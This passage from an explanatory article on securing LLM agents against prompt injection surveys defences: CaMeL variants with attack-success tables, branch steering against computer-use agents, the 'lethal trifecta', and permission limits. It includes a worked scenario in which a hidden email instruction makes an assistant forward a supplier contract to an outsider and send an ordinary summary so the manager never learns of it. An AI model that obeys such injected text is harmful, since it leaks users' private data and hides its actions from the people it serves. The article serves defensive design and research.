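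The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving planner can't read. They tested it with 949 combinations of a task and an injection for each model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
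| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The attacks were fixed, so the results in the last two rows don't establish that better models make CaMeL unnecessary. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may not hold against attackers who adapt. They also acknowledge that the interpreter they built on can lose track of some dependencies, which makes the guarantee weaker in the current software than in theory.

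Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and uses a standard verification tool to test rules about the order of events. For example, an agent that handles security alerts must never disconnect a computer without prior approval. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the tool returns that path and the planner tries again. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This shows what the new rules add, but Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

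Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for what might appear, such as a cookie banner. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. On 109 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent completed 28% with one attempt at each task and 57% with five.

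An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. In one test, the agent's plan included a step for clicking on a cookie banner, so it clicked on an advertisement that imitated one and ended up on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The checks they tried, such as asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen, did not reliably stop it.

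A partial version of the design may achieve little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate on agents that type commands into a computer. Like CaMeL, the gate derived its rules from the user's request alone, but it omitted CaMeL's full interpreter and quarantined model. The gate did not measurably reduce successful attacks, whereas using a model trained to resist injections did.

### Simpler limits

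Developers can limit the damage without CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

The most basic way to apply this is to give the agent few permissions. An assistant that only finds free times in a calendar doesn't need permission to delete appointments. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search a company's mailbox, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

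A second rule is never to let one agent have private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta". With all three, an injection can make the agent find private data and send it out. Damianakis and Psounis cite a real case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an attack could extract data without the victim clicking anything.

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but many useful agents need them all. Sometimes a developer can split the work. For example, if the task is to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, one model can read each file separately and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then get a false yes for itself but can't affect which other files are sent. This works only if the answer is too restricted to carry an instruction.

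Asking the user to confirm irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting files, is the easiest limit to add. But people stop reading confirmation requests that come too often, just as they start ignoring frequent false alarms. Willison notes that even experts can make mistakes when tired, as the security researcher Troy Hunt did when he fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even an attentive user can miss a secret encoded in invisible characters.

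Labels can reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent that plans around actions that will need approval. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, for example, Prudentia can ask the user once whether to trust the email instead of asking about each item. But a user who wrongly trusts the email has then approved all ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, the earlier system it builds on, and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals.

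### One email with and without limits

Suppose a purchasing manager tells an email assistant to summarise the day's messages and send the summary to Ruth, a colleague. One of the 30 messages comes from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to find the latest supplier contract and forward it to an outside address. The input filter misses the instruction.

An assistant without limits reads all 30 messages into one context window and follows the instruction. It searches the mailbox, forwards the contract, and then sends Ruth an ordinary summary, so the manager may never find out.

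Each of the following limits changes the outcome:

| Limit | What the hidden instruction can still achieve | Cost on a day without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to today's messages only | Today's messages may go to the attacker | The assistant can't look anything up in older mail |
| Permission to write drafts but not send them | A draft to the attacker, which the manager can delete | The manager has to send the summary |
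| Confirmation before sending | The contract goes out if the manager approves without reading | One extra question |
| Plan fixed before reading | A false summary | The assistant can't carry out requests found in the messages |
| Fixed plan and labels | A false summary, if Ruth may read all the messages | Extra questions whenever she may not |

With a fixed plan, the program has only three steps: get today's messages, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to Ruth. The hidden instruction reaches the quarantined model, but that model has no search tool and never receives the contract, so the theft fails even if the model's output follows the instruction.

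The labels also protect against a different mistake. If one message contains salary details that Ruth may not read, the summary inherits that restriction, and the assistant has to ask before sending it, even when there is no attack.

None of these limits guarantees a truthful summary. The stranger could make it include a false claim that a supplier has a new bank account, and Ruth might pay money into that account. If Ruth also uses an assistant, it may treat the summary as a message from a trusted colleague, which is the same failure as in the applicant database. The summary should therefore stay labeled as containing text from outside the company.

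Limits can also help reveal attacks that the filter missed. If the assistant without a fixed plan tries to search the mailbox but doesn't have permission, the failed attempt is a sign of such an attack. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls to catch these signs, since attackers will probably need several attempts.

### What the filter still has to do

Limits and filters reduce different parts of the risk. If an agent receives a attacks, the filter misses a share m of them, and each missed attack does harm h on average, the expected harm is

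a × m × h.

A filter lowers the chance that an attack goes undetected, while limits on an agent's permissions reduce the harm an undetected attack can do. An attacker who adapts can often push that chance up towards 1 by changing the wording, but no wording gives an agent a permission it doesn't have. This is a strong reason to set the limits first and then add a filter.

The filter is still useful for an agent. It may catch the false summary, which the limits don't prevent, and it can reduce how many suspicious actions users have to judge. Tallam and Miller recommend screening the user's request as well, because CaMeL trusts it completely. Some tasks also don't allow strict limits. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a client's email requests, nobody can set the plan before the agent reads the email.

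In a chat, there may be no later action to restrict. If someone asks a model how to make a chemical weapon, the answer itself is harmful, so removing the model's tools doesn't help. A classifier on the output can stop the answer, but that is a filter too. Checks on who is using the service can help, but they don't make a dangerous answer safe. So h stays high, and the developer has to keep m low, as Anthropic tried to do with its classifiers.

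A chatbot with a narrow purpose falls between the two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss one for a furniture shop. A filter that only checks whether a message is about furniture can fail if someone adds an unrelated request to a question about sofas. A stricter design compares each message with a list of permitted requests and carries out only the closest match. An attacker might still trigger the wrong request, but every request on the list is presumably safe. The shop can accept that some customers' requests won't be on the list, but a general assistant can't work this way because people use it for almost anything.
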